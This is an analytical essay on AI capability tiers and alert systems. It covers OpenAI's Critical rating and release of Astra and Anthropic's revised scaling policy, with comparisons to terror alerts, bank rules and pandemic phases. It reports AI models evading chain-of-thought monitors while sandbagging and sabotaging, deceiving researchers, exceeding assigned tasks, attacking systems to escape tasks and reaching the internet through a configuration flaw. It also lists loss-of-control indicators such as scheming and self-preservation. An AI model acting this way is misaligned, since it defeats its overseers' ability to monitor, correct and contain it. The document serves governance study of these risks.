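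That rule applies whether or not a model is rated Critical, but its weak point is speed. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting a concern, so a model could keep going for up to an hour before anyone stopped it.

On August 28, OpenAI restarted its largest training run, for future versions of Astra, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. After a halt, the framework requires only that the company specify suitable safeguards before resuming development. It doesn't require anyone outside the company to check them first, and OpenAI did not mention such a check when it reported the restart.

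Four days after the restart, OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical. By then the company had much better evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In separate work led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

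OpenAI therefore paused while it was unsure of the rating, and had resumed the largest run by the time it was sure. That is partly a success for the precautionary approach, because engineers strengthened the safeguards before the evidence was complete. But it also means that OpenAI never had to halt development of a model it had already rated Critical. It announced the rating and judged the safeguards good enough for release in the same post.

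It is hard to tell from outside whether Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the other 8.5% succeed and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has filters and account monitoring to catch what refusals miss, so this is not an estimate of the actual danger. But the phrase "sufficiently minimize" gives no threshold for judging whether 91.5% is enough.

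OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding systems to get out of a very hard task, as its agents had done in July. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, although OpenAI designed and ran the test itself.

The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first warning. At first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. More people doing defensive work were to get access later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists other measures, including encrypting saved copies of the model, requiring it to pass a behavior test before staff could use it, and monitoring all outside use that involved tools.

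OpenAI chose the restricted group, the encryption and the extent of the monitoring. The framework did not specify this package. To be released, a Critical model has to meet the same general requirement as a High one.

OpenAI was relying on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, but findings in the *Safety overview* raise doubts about this safeguard. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling that text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to perform badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage.

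In these tests, people had instructed the model to evade detection, and OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor to break security rules. But the framework requires the safeguards of a High or Critical model to hold up against any ability to undermine them that testers discover. OpenAI released Astra while still investigating what the results meant.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the November safeguards

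On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned an October launch, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026). In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

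These are faults of behavior, which the Preparedness Framework covers only indirectly. OpenAI can show that a powerful model is safe by finding very few signs of deception or scheming, and a model that deceived its testers would do badly on that measure. But the company can also make its case in other ways, such as by showing that its monitors would catch harmful actions or that the model lacks the access needed to do harm. The framework therefore gave OpenAI grounds for holding the model back, but it sets no standard of behavior that a model must meet.

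OpenAI's cancellation of a flagship launch may have cost more than any other step in the sequence, and no tier required it. Anthropic similarly restricted Claude Mythos Preview without a cyber threshold. Outside pressure may have influenced OpenAI. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) linked the decision to a wider push in the industry to slow development of more autonomous systems until safety measures catch up.

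OpenAI was already in another pause at the time. Its monitors had detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 while it investigated and fixed the error. The monitors' detection triggered this pause, so OpenAI didn't have to assign the model to a tier first.

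OpenAI set out its new approach on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. According to EconoTimes, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access and has teams of its models try to break out. If one reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically.

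OpenAI also said that it can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop a job. The output of its most capable research models also stops if the control system becomes unavailable. This is a large improvement on the August procedure, in which people might have spent half an hour deciding. Stopping output when the control system is unavailable also protects against a failure of the alarm, which a written list of actions cannot do.

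These reviews and automatic stops also make the tier less important, because many protections now apply at each stage of a model's life, before anyone has rated it. This addresses much of the timing problem that the July incident revealed. But the reviews still require judgment, and OpenAI's own leaders decide whether a model has passed.

OpenAI still rates its models. A second EconoTimes headline from November 18 reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, the next version, was High for AI self-improvement, High for biology and chemistry, and Critical for cybersecurity. The new self-improvement rating was mostly an announcement and triggered almost no new action, because the only preset action the 2025 framework attaches to that tier is security at the High standard, which the model already needed because of its biology rating.

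### Rewriting the rules while using them

The tier probably influenced what OpenAI did with Astra. The company had defined Critical cyber ability more than a year earlier, so in August its staff did not first have to argue over whether such an ability would matter. They paused work before they were certain, and the universal monitoring of Astra followed directly from the finding. OpenAI might have done all this without the threshold because of the July incident, but the incident alone doesn't explain why it treated Astra more strictly than its other models.

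The most serious objection is that OpenAI announced a rewrite of its rules while it was applying them. Between August 7 and September 3, it wrote the new controls, decided it had met them, restarted its largest run, set Astra's rating and released the model. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was applying the 2025 text, the new controls or a draft nobody outside the company had seen.

OpenAI can reasonably reply that it had expected to revise the framework before any model reached Critical, and that the unfinished rule had to be completed. It told the public about the changes, and those it announced in August added protections. Organizations often have to adapt their plans in an emergency. Strategic Air Command, for example, spent the first hours of the October 1973 alert canceling measures in its own manual that didn't suit the situation.

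But the Air Force had a manual to depart from, and its commanders did not decide for themselves what DEFCON 3 meant. OpenAI had almost no list of safeguards for the Critical tier, so its written policy would have done little to stop less careful managers from choosing weaker controls. The company was also under intense scrutiny after the July incident, which gave it unusually strong reasons to be careful. The case is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI was willing to do that August than of how well a written trigger would restrain a company that wanted to go faster.

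*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that applied the rules. OpenAI says the team remains. If the report is right, the company reorganized its catastrophic-risk specialists weeks before its first Critical finding.

A company could reduce the problem by letting staff add protections at any time but making them wait until after a decision on the model before removing any, unless the board agrees. This rule would have allowed OpenAI's August changes. It would also let outsiders rely on the old text as a minimum while the company worked on a new one.

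The law may not provide that minimum. When OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework for Californian and European rules in May, it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. In the new document, OpenAI wrote that it would continue to "use and evolve" the Preparedness Framework. It is therefore unclear whether a regulator could enforce the halt at Critical or whether the halt is only a promise that OpenAI can revise.

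The rewrite was still unfinished on September 28, the day OpenAI confirmed it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that day, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be "safety cases," the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was working on a framework to formalize these practices.

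OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, so it has spent more than three months rating and releasing models under one that it has said no longer fits them.

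## Why levels are set for the wrong reasons and are hard to lower

Whoever declares a level often has to bear the consequences. An AI developer that puts its own model in a higher tier may have to delay a launch, and a government that goes to red alert may have to close its offices. The more disruptive the preset action, the stronger the incentive to decide that the risk hasn't reached that level.

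### The price of speaking up

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model will help someone cause a disaster. The disaster would cost society $40 billion, including $2 billion to the company in lawsuits and lost business. If the company moves the model to a higher tier, the extra safeguards will prevent the disaster, but the delay will cost $500 million.

Acting makes sense when the expected loss is larger than the cost of acting:

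chance of disaster × size of the loss > cost of acting

| Whose losses count | Loss in a disaster | Expected loss at 5% | Cost of acting | Acting pays if the chance is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's | $2 billion | $100 million | $500 million | above 25% |
| Everyone's | $40 billion | $2 billion | $500 million | above 1.25% |

On average, staying silent saves the developer $400 million, but this costs everyone combined $1.5 billion. The developer's interest conflicts with the collective interest whenever the chance of disaster is between 1.25% and 25%.

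Developers write their thresholds in vague phrases such as "significantly help," so staff can interpret each doubtful test result, without lying, in the way that lets the launch go ahead.

A harsher preset action makes the problem worse. If the higher tier required a pause costing $2 billion, the developer would be better off staying silent unless disaster was certain. Yet people who write safety frameworks naturally attach the most drastic action to the highest tier, where an honest rating matters most.

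The example leaves out employees who care about the public, and it assumes that the company judges its own risk correctly. Companies do sometimes declare expensive levels. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, but by then the company had judged its safeguards good enough for release, so the rating no longer prevented a launch.

### Yellow, to avoid red

American officials raised the national terror alert to orange on February 7, 2003. They lowered it to yellow on February 27, less than three weeks before the invasion of Iraq. Ashcroft and Ridge (2003), in *Joint Statement of Attorney General John Ashcroft and Secretary of Homeland Security*, attributed the change to a review of the intelligence.

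However, Daily Alert's *U.S. Lowers Warning Level to "Yellow"* (2003) summarizes a New York Times story in which other senior officials described the intelligence about a possible al-Qaeda attack as still alarming and expected the alert to return to orange just before the invasion. Shapiro and Cohen quote an anonymous official as saying that the administration did not want to end up at red, which would mean shutting public facilities and "could create a real panic."

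This reasoning makes sense only if people react more to a change in the level than to the level itself. Officials expected the war to increase the threat. From orange, they could show the increase only by going to red, but from yellow they could go to orange. They raised the level to orange on March 17, as President Bush gave Saddam Hussein a final ultimatum. They returned it to yellow in April, as the major fighting wound down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Terrorist Threat Level Declines as War Winds Down*.

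The cost of red therefore distorted the choice between orange and yellow. For 18 days, police chiefs saw a level that officials privately expected to raise again. The only evidence for this motive is one anonymous remark, and the intelligence review may also have been a real reason. But if the threat had really fallen, officials would probably not have expected to return to orange so soon.

Shapiro and Cohen also describe pressure to raise the level. In 2005 Tom Ridge, by then out of office, recalled that some people had been very aggressive about raising it, and that his side had answered, "For that?" The federal officials who wanted an alert did not pay for local police overtime, which Washington reimbursed only in part and only in some places. Officials are likely to set a level too low if they bear its cost and too high if someone else does.

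In September 2003, DHS adopted an internal rule to raise the level only on credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack in the United States, but the rule did little to help. In July 2005, after the London bombings, DHS raised the level for mass transit to orange, although its secretary, Michael Chertoff, said there was no specific, credible information about an imminent attack in the country.

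### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, implied that the company would pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which left the promise out.

Anthropic said its original plan had partly failed. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it a clear moment to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models entered a "zone of ambiguity," in which biology tests could neither confirm nor rule out the danger. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

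Governments had moved slowly, and some protections for the upper tiers looked impossible for one company to provide alone. RAND, an American research organization, has called its highest security standard for model weights "currently not possible." Anthropic could have defined its upper tiers loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop if-then commitments, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that a promise drives a company to do better work when the target is ambitious but achievable. His example is the effort to make models resist jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons, which took engineers, customer support and outside partners who all had other priorities. He believes Anthropic would not have managed it without something like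 the policy.

In his view, the upper tiers had the opposite effect. People took them to require protecting the weights against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance their models would reach those tiers within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. Staff would then be under constant pressure to argue that each model was below the threshold or that the protections were good enough.

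Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would work as an alarm. He expects that in the politics of 2026 it would make the company look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He thinks a company leading the race is in a better position to propose a draw than one that has dropped out. He does not rule out a pause, but he objects to promising one in advance because he does not think anyone can write down the right conditions.

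Adding a rival to the example changes the result. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and most people refused by one can turn to the other. If only one developer acts, the chance of disaster falls from 5% to 4%. That is worth $400 million to everyone combined, less than the $500 million it costs. If both act, the chance falls to zero, which is worth $2 billion and costs $1 billion. Even a developer that counted everyone's losses would therefore refuse to act alone but would sign an agreement to act together.

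The answer changes if a pause might persuade the rival to follow. With a chance q that it does, the average gain to everyone, in billions of dollars, is:

q × (2 − 1) + (1 − q) × (0.4 − 0.5)

This is positive when q is above about 9%. With these invented figures, a fairly small chance of setting an example justifies pausing alone. Karnofsky and his critics disagree mostly about how large that chance really is.

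Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, assess the change for GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance. They disliked it at first and became more positive. The old promise was weaker than it looked, since a footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if rivals did not match them. They think Anthropic had three choices once the promise became too expensive:

- It could pause and fall behind.
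- It could invoke the footnote, which would tempt it to argue that its own addition to the risk was small.
- It could drop the promise openly and offer something else.

They prefer openness. The replacements are a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of nonbinding public goals and "Risk Reports" every three to six months, which also cover internal models that pose significantly more risk than the public ones.

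Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have credibly signaled danger, and they doubt that a report admitting high risk while defending a release would provoke the same reaction. They fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the new reports. They think Anthropic could have added easy binding steps, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing models above a certain capability.

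Critics complain mainly about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with admitting the change early but argues that it broke promises people had relied on. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees told him that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had told a skeptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear." He later explained that he had meant it was clear where the lines were, not that Anthropic could never move them. Another employee, Drake Thomas, conceded that early statements by staff had sounded far more ironclad than they should have, and called this poor judgment.

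Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, said that AI companies promise expensive safety measures for later and renege "as soon as the bill comes due." He could recall only one exception. The worked example predicts the same behavior. OpenAI's halt in September 2026 is evidence against that prediction, because the company said the halt came at "a real competitive cost." But the halt followed a security incident and lasted only about eleven days, so it doesn't show that a company would keep a promise to stop for months.

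The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Habryka considered the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted the company to be held responsible for breaking its word. Karnofsky never expected the policy to produce a long voluntary pause. He works at Anthropic and his wife is its president, so he has an obvious interest in the company, but his account of the incentive doesn't depend on trusting him. A company's own promise is a poor trigger for the most burdensome actions if he is right, and also if his critics are right that the company will break such promises.

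Anthropic's upper risk levels now in effect lead to an announcement instead of a preset action. Karnofsky expects this to make the company more honest, since staff can report a high risk without committing the company to a ruinous response. In the example, reporting the 5% risk now costs the developer almost nothing instead of $500 million, so it has little reason to hide the risk, but reporting it no longer prevents the disaster.

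An early result fits Karnofsky's prediction. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. A similar threshold in the old policy implied a level of security against state-backed thieves that Karnofsky thought unachievable without a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attaches much lighter duties to the current threshold, including security research, fuller logs of AI development and outside review of a risk report. But Anthropic had another reason to be frank, because the law punishes companies that mislead investors.

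### Clauses about rivals

Several policies have included a way out if competitors behave worse:

| Policy | When the company may lower its protections | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless actor is heading for imminent global catastrophe, and AI would help stop it | No detailed conditions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections | Acknowledge the overall risk, including its own, and press the US government to regulate |
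| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections | Confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it adds little risk, and stay more protective than the rival |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced its clause in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it that month. The requirement to announce any reduction in protection is useful because outsiders would learn of it. The rest of the clause depends on OpenAI's own judgment. If its filters blocked 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's blocked 50%, OpenAI could lower its own rate to 55% and still be more protective than the rival.

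The condition about adding little risk has another weakness, which it shares with Anthropic's 2024 clause. Each of five companies could correctly conclude that loosening its own safeguards would raise the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. If all five loosened their safeguards, the chance would rise by five points.

Until 2026, Anthropic promised strong protections that it could lower if rivals were lax. It now promises weaker ones and will adopt stronger ones if rivals do so too, or if it has a clear lead. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, promised that Anthropic would do at least as well as its competitors if all of them were transparently doing the right thing. The company has also promised a serious effort to match any rival whose safeguards are more effective, provided the cost is similar. Promises that depend on what rivals do require information that companies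 rarely have. Karnofsky points out that it is hard to know what protections a competitor uses, especially on models that only the competitor's staff can access.

OpenAI proposed a common standard on November 30. In *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

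The two-developer example supports that argument. But Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. If no one checks compliance, each developer still does better by quietly exceeding the limit while the others respect it.

### Levels that never come down

Levels can also be hard to lower. The task force that reviewed the color-coded terror alerts in 2009 saw the level's tendency to rise more easily than it fell as a central weakness. "The escalators need to run both ways," it wrote in the summary published by Security Debrief.

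An official who lowers an alert gets the blame if an attack soon follows. Leaving the alert in place avoids that risk, and others pay for the extra guards. The task force called it "institutionally difficult" for DHS to lower a level. It intended its 15-day limit as a "forcing mechanism" that would lower an alert by default unless credible intelligence justified keeping it up.

Under the proposal, someone would have to make a case for keeping an alert in place, whereas the old system required a case for lowering it. The last orange alert for aviation lasted about 1,720 days. With a 15-day limit, officials would have had to produce new intelligence more than a hundred times to keep it in place.

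Expiry dates work only if renewal is hard. The DHS bulletins that began in 2015 also had expiry dates, but for two years the department replaced each one as it ran out. Requiring new evidence for each renewal, as the task force proposed, should work better than an expiry date alone.

A capability tier should not expire after 15 days by default, because the safeguards would end while the danger remained. A model that could help make a weapon on Monday can still do so a month later, whether or not anyone has tried. Its practical abilities may even grow as users find better tools and prompts.

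A developer that assigned a tier as a precaution could in principle lower it based on new evidence. But Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months after Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections, the company still could not show whether the risk was high or low, so it kept the protections.

Otherwise, only the company's response or its definition of the level can change. Engineers can find safeguards that are as effective but less inconvenient, for instance by exempting verified biologists from a filter. The company can restrict access to the model or withdraw it, unless it has published the weights, in which case it cannot recall the copies.

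The company can also move the threshold. This is reasonable when circumstances have changed, for example when software makers have fixed the kinds of flaws a model can exploit. A threshold defined by expected harm, like Google DeepMind's, allows for such changes, while one defined only by ability, like OpenAI's, does not.

But a company can also move a threshold because a model is getting close to it. Until February 2026, Anthropic had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to publish a case that it had dealt with the risks. That month, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. In version 3.0 it dropped this threshold and kept only a higher one. Thomas wrote that staff had been discussing a rewrite of this kind since January 2025, so Anthropic did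 not devise it for one model, but an outsider who saw only the timing could reasonably have suspected that it did.

A rule for lowering tiers should therefore cover both the safeguards and the wording of the thresholds. It could state what evidence would justify a lighter safeguard and require that a new threshold apply only to models the company has not yet begun to assess. Automatic expiry suits measures that respond to a specific situation, such as extra staff on call after a break-in or a pause while engineers fix a fault.

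### Changing the incentive

A cheap first step can help by letting a developer gather information before committing to the expensive response. Suppose the developer in the example can spend $20 million on two more weeks of testing, which will show for certain whether the model would cause a disaster. There is a 95% chance that the tests clear the model. If they don't, the company will pay $500 million to avoid a certain loss of $2 billion. Its average cost is $20 million plus 5% of $500 million, or $45 million, compared with the $100 million it expects to lose by staying silent, so it will run the tests out of self-interest.

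This depends on good tests. Suppose instead that in one case out of three the tests raise the estimated chance of disaster to 15%, and otherwise they rule it out. At 15%, the developer's expected loss is $300 million, still less than the cost of acting, while everyone's expected loss is $6 billion. The developer will launch whatever the tests show, so it has no reason to pay for them. Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" in biology looks more like this case.

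Small steps also carry a risk. Chris Painter of METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, liked the openness of Anthropic's new policy. But he worried that without a fixed line that could halt development, danger might rise slowly with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

Another remedy is to give the decision to someone who doesn't pay the $500 million. An authority that counted everyone's losses would act at a 1.25% chance of disaster, while the developer would wait until the chance reached 25%. Anthropic's policy comes close to endorsing this by recommending that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether the arguments are good enough.

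An outside authority is biased too. It has reason to be overly cautious, because the public will blame it for a disaster it allowed, while few people will notice a useful product it delayed. The same pressure kept the aviation threat level at orange for years. The authority also depends on test results from the company it is judging, unless it can test the models itself.

### Bank capital rules as a test of triggers in law

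Congress has tried to remove this kind of discretion by law. In the 1980s, American regulators often let failing savings and loan associations, which specialized in home mortgages, stay open in the hope that they would recover. Many did not, and the losses grew. In 1991 Congress responded with a set of rules called prompt corrective action. Regulators sort banks into five categories, mainly by their capital, the cushion of owners' money that absorbs losses:

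| Category | Main consequence |
|---|---|
| Well capitalized | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalized | Limits on some kinds of deposits |
| Undercapitalized | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Regulators must impose stronger measures, such as a forced sale of shares or new managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | Regulators must normally take over the bank within 90 days |

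On paper, this is close to an ideal trigger because the law attaches an action to each level, the measure is a number, and regulators have limited discretion to delay.

GAO reviewed the results in 2011, after the financial crisis had brought down hundreds of banks. Regulators had used the rules about ten times as often since 2008. Yet every bank that failed after going through the process because its capital had fallen caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund. As a share of the banks' assets, these losses were about the same as for failed banks that had not gone through it. GAO's main explanation was that capital is a late sign of trouble, since a bank's loans may already have gone bad by the time its capital falls.

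Regulators told GAO that the rules did make closures more orderly and encourage banks to raise capital. The comparison of losses also covers only banks that failed, so it leaves out any bank that raised money and survived. GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers that would force them to act earlier.

AI regulation would start from a worse position than bank regulation, because no measure of a model's danger is as good as a capital ratio. A law that relied on developers' own tiers would also repeat a weakness of the bank rules. A bank values its own loans, and it has reason to admit losses late because admitting them pushes it into a lower category. Legal triggers would probably work better if they were events that a company cannot easily reinterpret, such as a model breaking into an outside system or completing a standard simulated cyberattack. Perplexity has some of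 the same appeal, since a developer can calculate it during training, but it measures general ability, not danger.

### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would change a developer's reasons to stay silent.

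Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could block a model, but the bill itself would not set a risk level at which a developer had to act.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer would gain much less by staying silent about a risk, because it would still need permission to launch. It could still present its test results in the best light, and the regulator would need enough skill to notice. Approval before release would also come too late for a case like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while the model was still being tested.

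The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would deal with that gap by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would raise the developer's stake in the worked example. With a 5% chance of disaster, spending $500 million on prevention would make financial sense only if the company expected a disaster to cost it more than $10 billion. Few companies could pay the full $40 billion, and the liability might not cover a disaster that a user caused on purpose.

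The draft would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, which goes further than any company's current promise. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, while OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning about it.

All three proposals would let the government block a model, but Transformer's account mentions no level at which it would have to do so. Regulators in the 1980s could also have closed failing savings and loans sooner, but they often chose to wait, so Congress wrote the 1991 rules.

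## Alert levels for AI emergencies that involve many organizations

In an emergency that spreads beyond one company, nobody can give orders to everyone who needs to respond. By contrast, a company can order its own staff to act when a model reaches a capability tier, and a law can require a regulator to act when a bank's capital falls below a set level.

Suppose thieves may have copied the weights of a model that is very good at hacking. The developer finds an odd download in its logs, a cloud company notices an unfamiliar customer running a very large model, and an intelligence agency hears a criminal group boasting. Say the chance of a theft was 1% beforehand, and each clue is five times as likely if the theft happened as if it didn't. An organization with one clue should put the chance at about 5% and might reasonably do nothing. If the clues are independent, someone who had all three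 would multiply the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 125 and put the chance at about 56%.

Each organization would also respond differently. The developer would lock down its servers, the cloud company would search for copies, and hospitals would install security updates. A shared alert level could start all of these responses at once, but only if each organization had agreed beforehand on what to do at that level. Otherwise, whoever declared the level would have to persuade each organization separately, as US officials did with the terror alerts.

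### What pandemic phase 6 set off

The World Health Organization (WHO) used to grade flu outbreaks in six phases. After a new H1N1 "swine flu" virus appeared in 2009, WHO moved from phase 3 to phase 4 on April 27 and to phase 5 on April 29, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010). WHO declared phase 6, a pandemic, on June 11, when 74 countries and territories had confirmed cases. The phases measured how far a virus had spread, not how many people it killed.

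Several European governments had tied spending to that declaration. After a bird flu scare, some had signed "sleeping contracts" with vaccine makers in 2006 and 2007 that would take effect when WHO declared a pandemic. The main account, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), is critical of WHO. A review committee much more sympathetic to WHO confirmed the link in a 2011 WHO report, *Strengthening response to pandemics and other public-health emergencies*. WHO could not make any government buy vaccine, and its declaration triggered purchases only because governments had written it into their contracts.

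Klaus Stöhr, who ran WHO's pandemic preparedness until 2007, said that the agency wanted governments to start their plans at phase 6 "whether they thought it was urgent or not." DEFCON works the same way, except that it relies on a chain of command, while the governments had bound themselves by contract.

However, governments had spent years developing these plans for H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from person to person. H1N1 spread easily, and the vast majority of patients never needed a hospital. Because phase 6 depended on spread alone, it triggered purchases planned for a much deadlier virus.

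France ordered 94 million doses and cancelled 50 million. By March 2010 it had vaccinated 5.7 million people and had 25 million doses left that would expire that year. The vaccines cost €365 million, or about €64 for each person vaccinated. British officials first expected about 65,000 deaths and had recorded 360 by January 2010.

These figures were hard to foresee in mid-2009. In an early study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. Governments had to order vaccine before they could learn how typical these cases were. Keiji Fukuda, WHO's adviser on pandemic flu, argued that it was better to face a moderate pandemic with plenty of vaccine than a severe one with too little.

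Countries also responded very differently to the same phase. Poland's health minister refused to buy the vaccine because the manufacturers wanted the government to accept full responsibility for side effects and asked up to three times the price of ordinary flu vaccine. Wealthier governments with provisional contracts took almost everything the manufacturers could produce, according to *Transparency in Negotiation of European Union With Big Pharma on COVID-19 Vaccines*. WHO eventually sent 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, after long delays. *"No Regrets" Purchasing in a Pandemic* (Thornton, Wilson and Gandhi, 2022) concludes that advance contracts can secure supplies as intended, but that they also lead buyers to order and pay too much and have added to inequality between countries.

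The full Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe endorsed its committee's criticism on June 24, 2010, condemning a waste of public money and "unjustified scares." Critics suspected that drug companies had influenced the declaration. WHO had made this easier to believe by keeping the names of its emergency committee's members secret. In May 2009 it had also removed a phrase about "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a description of pandemics on its website, without explaining why.

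The review committee found no evidence of commercial influence and concluded that WHO had waited to declare phase 6 until the spread was undeniable. Some of the reviewers had apparently sat on the emergency committee whose advice they were judging, which weakens the finding. However, the review committee had access to WHO's confidential documents, and no critic had produced direct evidence of such influence. The Assembly made a good case that WHO had been secretive and that governments had wasted money, but it did not show that anyone had been corrupt.

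Phase 6, the highest phase, activated the contracts but was much less effective as an announcement. *Pandemic Public Health Paradox*, a study of five European countries, found that news coverage peaked in the week of phases 4 and 5 and had only smaller peaks afterward. The contracts bound governments and manufacturers, but patients still had to be persuaded to get vaccinated, and by December 2009 only about 10% of people in Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Ireland had done so.

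The review committee called the scale "needlessly complex" and said it had more stages than different responses. It suggested three phases and a separate measure of severity. WHO's 2013 guidance adopted four global phases (interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition). The phases now describe the global situation, while each government decides what to do based on its own risk assessment.

This turned a shared trigger back into an announcement to governments. It avoids France's problem but loses the advantage of everyone starting at once. Governments could instead have kept the trigger and tied it to a cheaper first step, such as reserving factory capacity at phase 6, then bought doses only when data on severity came in.

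### Warning levels for loss of control

The most developed proposal for an AI alert scale comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American research organization. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to spot a coming attack. They list seven "indicators" that people may be losing control of AI systems:

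- scheming, or pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of the people operating the system
- deception
- self-preserving behavior, such as avoiding shutdown
- acquiring resources without permission
- goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but is the wrong one elsewhere
- drift, a gradual loss of good behavior after release

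An "indication" is documented evidence that one of these has occurred. The level depends on how common and how serious the indications are:

| Level | Name | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (white) | Baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1 (green) | Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 (yellow) | Medium | Isolated incidents in products, or several research findings about one indicator |
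| 3 (orange) | High | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, or two indicators together |
| 4 (red) | Severe | Widespread incidents, three indicators in one case, deliberate concealment, or measurable harm |
| 5 (black) | Emergency | Controls fail, corrections don't work, and harm occurs on a large scale |

The levels do not require anyone to act. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe them as thresholds for an escalated response but leave concrete measures to later publications. They cite DEFCON and WHO's pandemic phases as models, but both of those were tied to written plans or contracts. A company or ministry that heard "level 3" would not know from the level what to do, like an American police chief who heard "orange" under the color-coded terrorism alert system.

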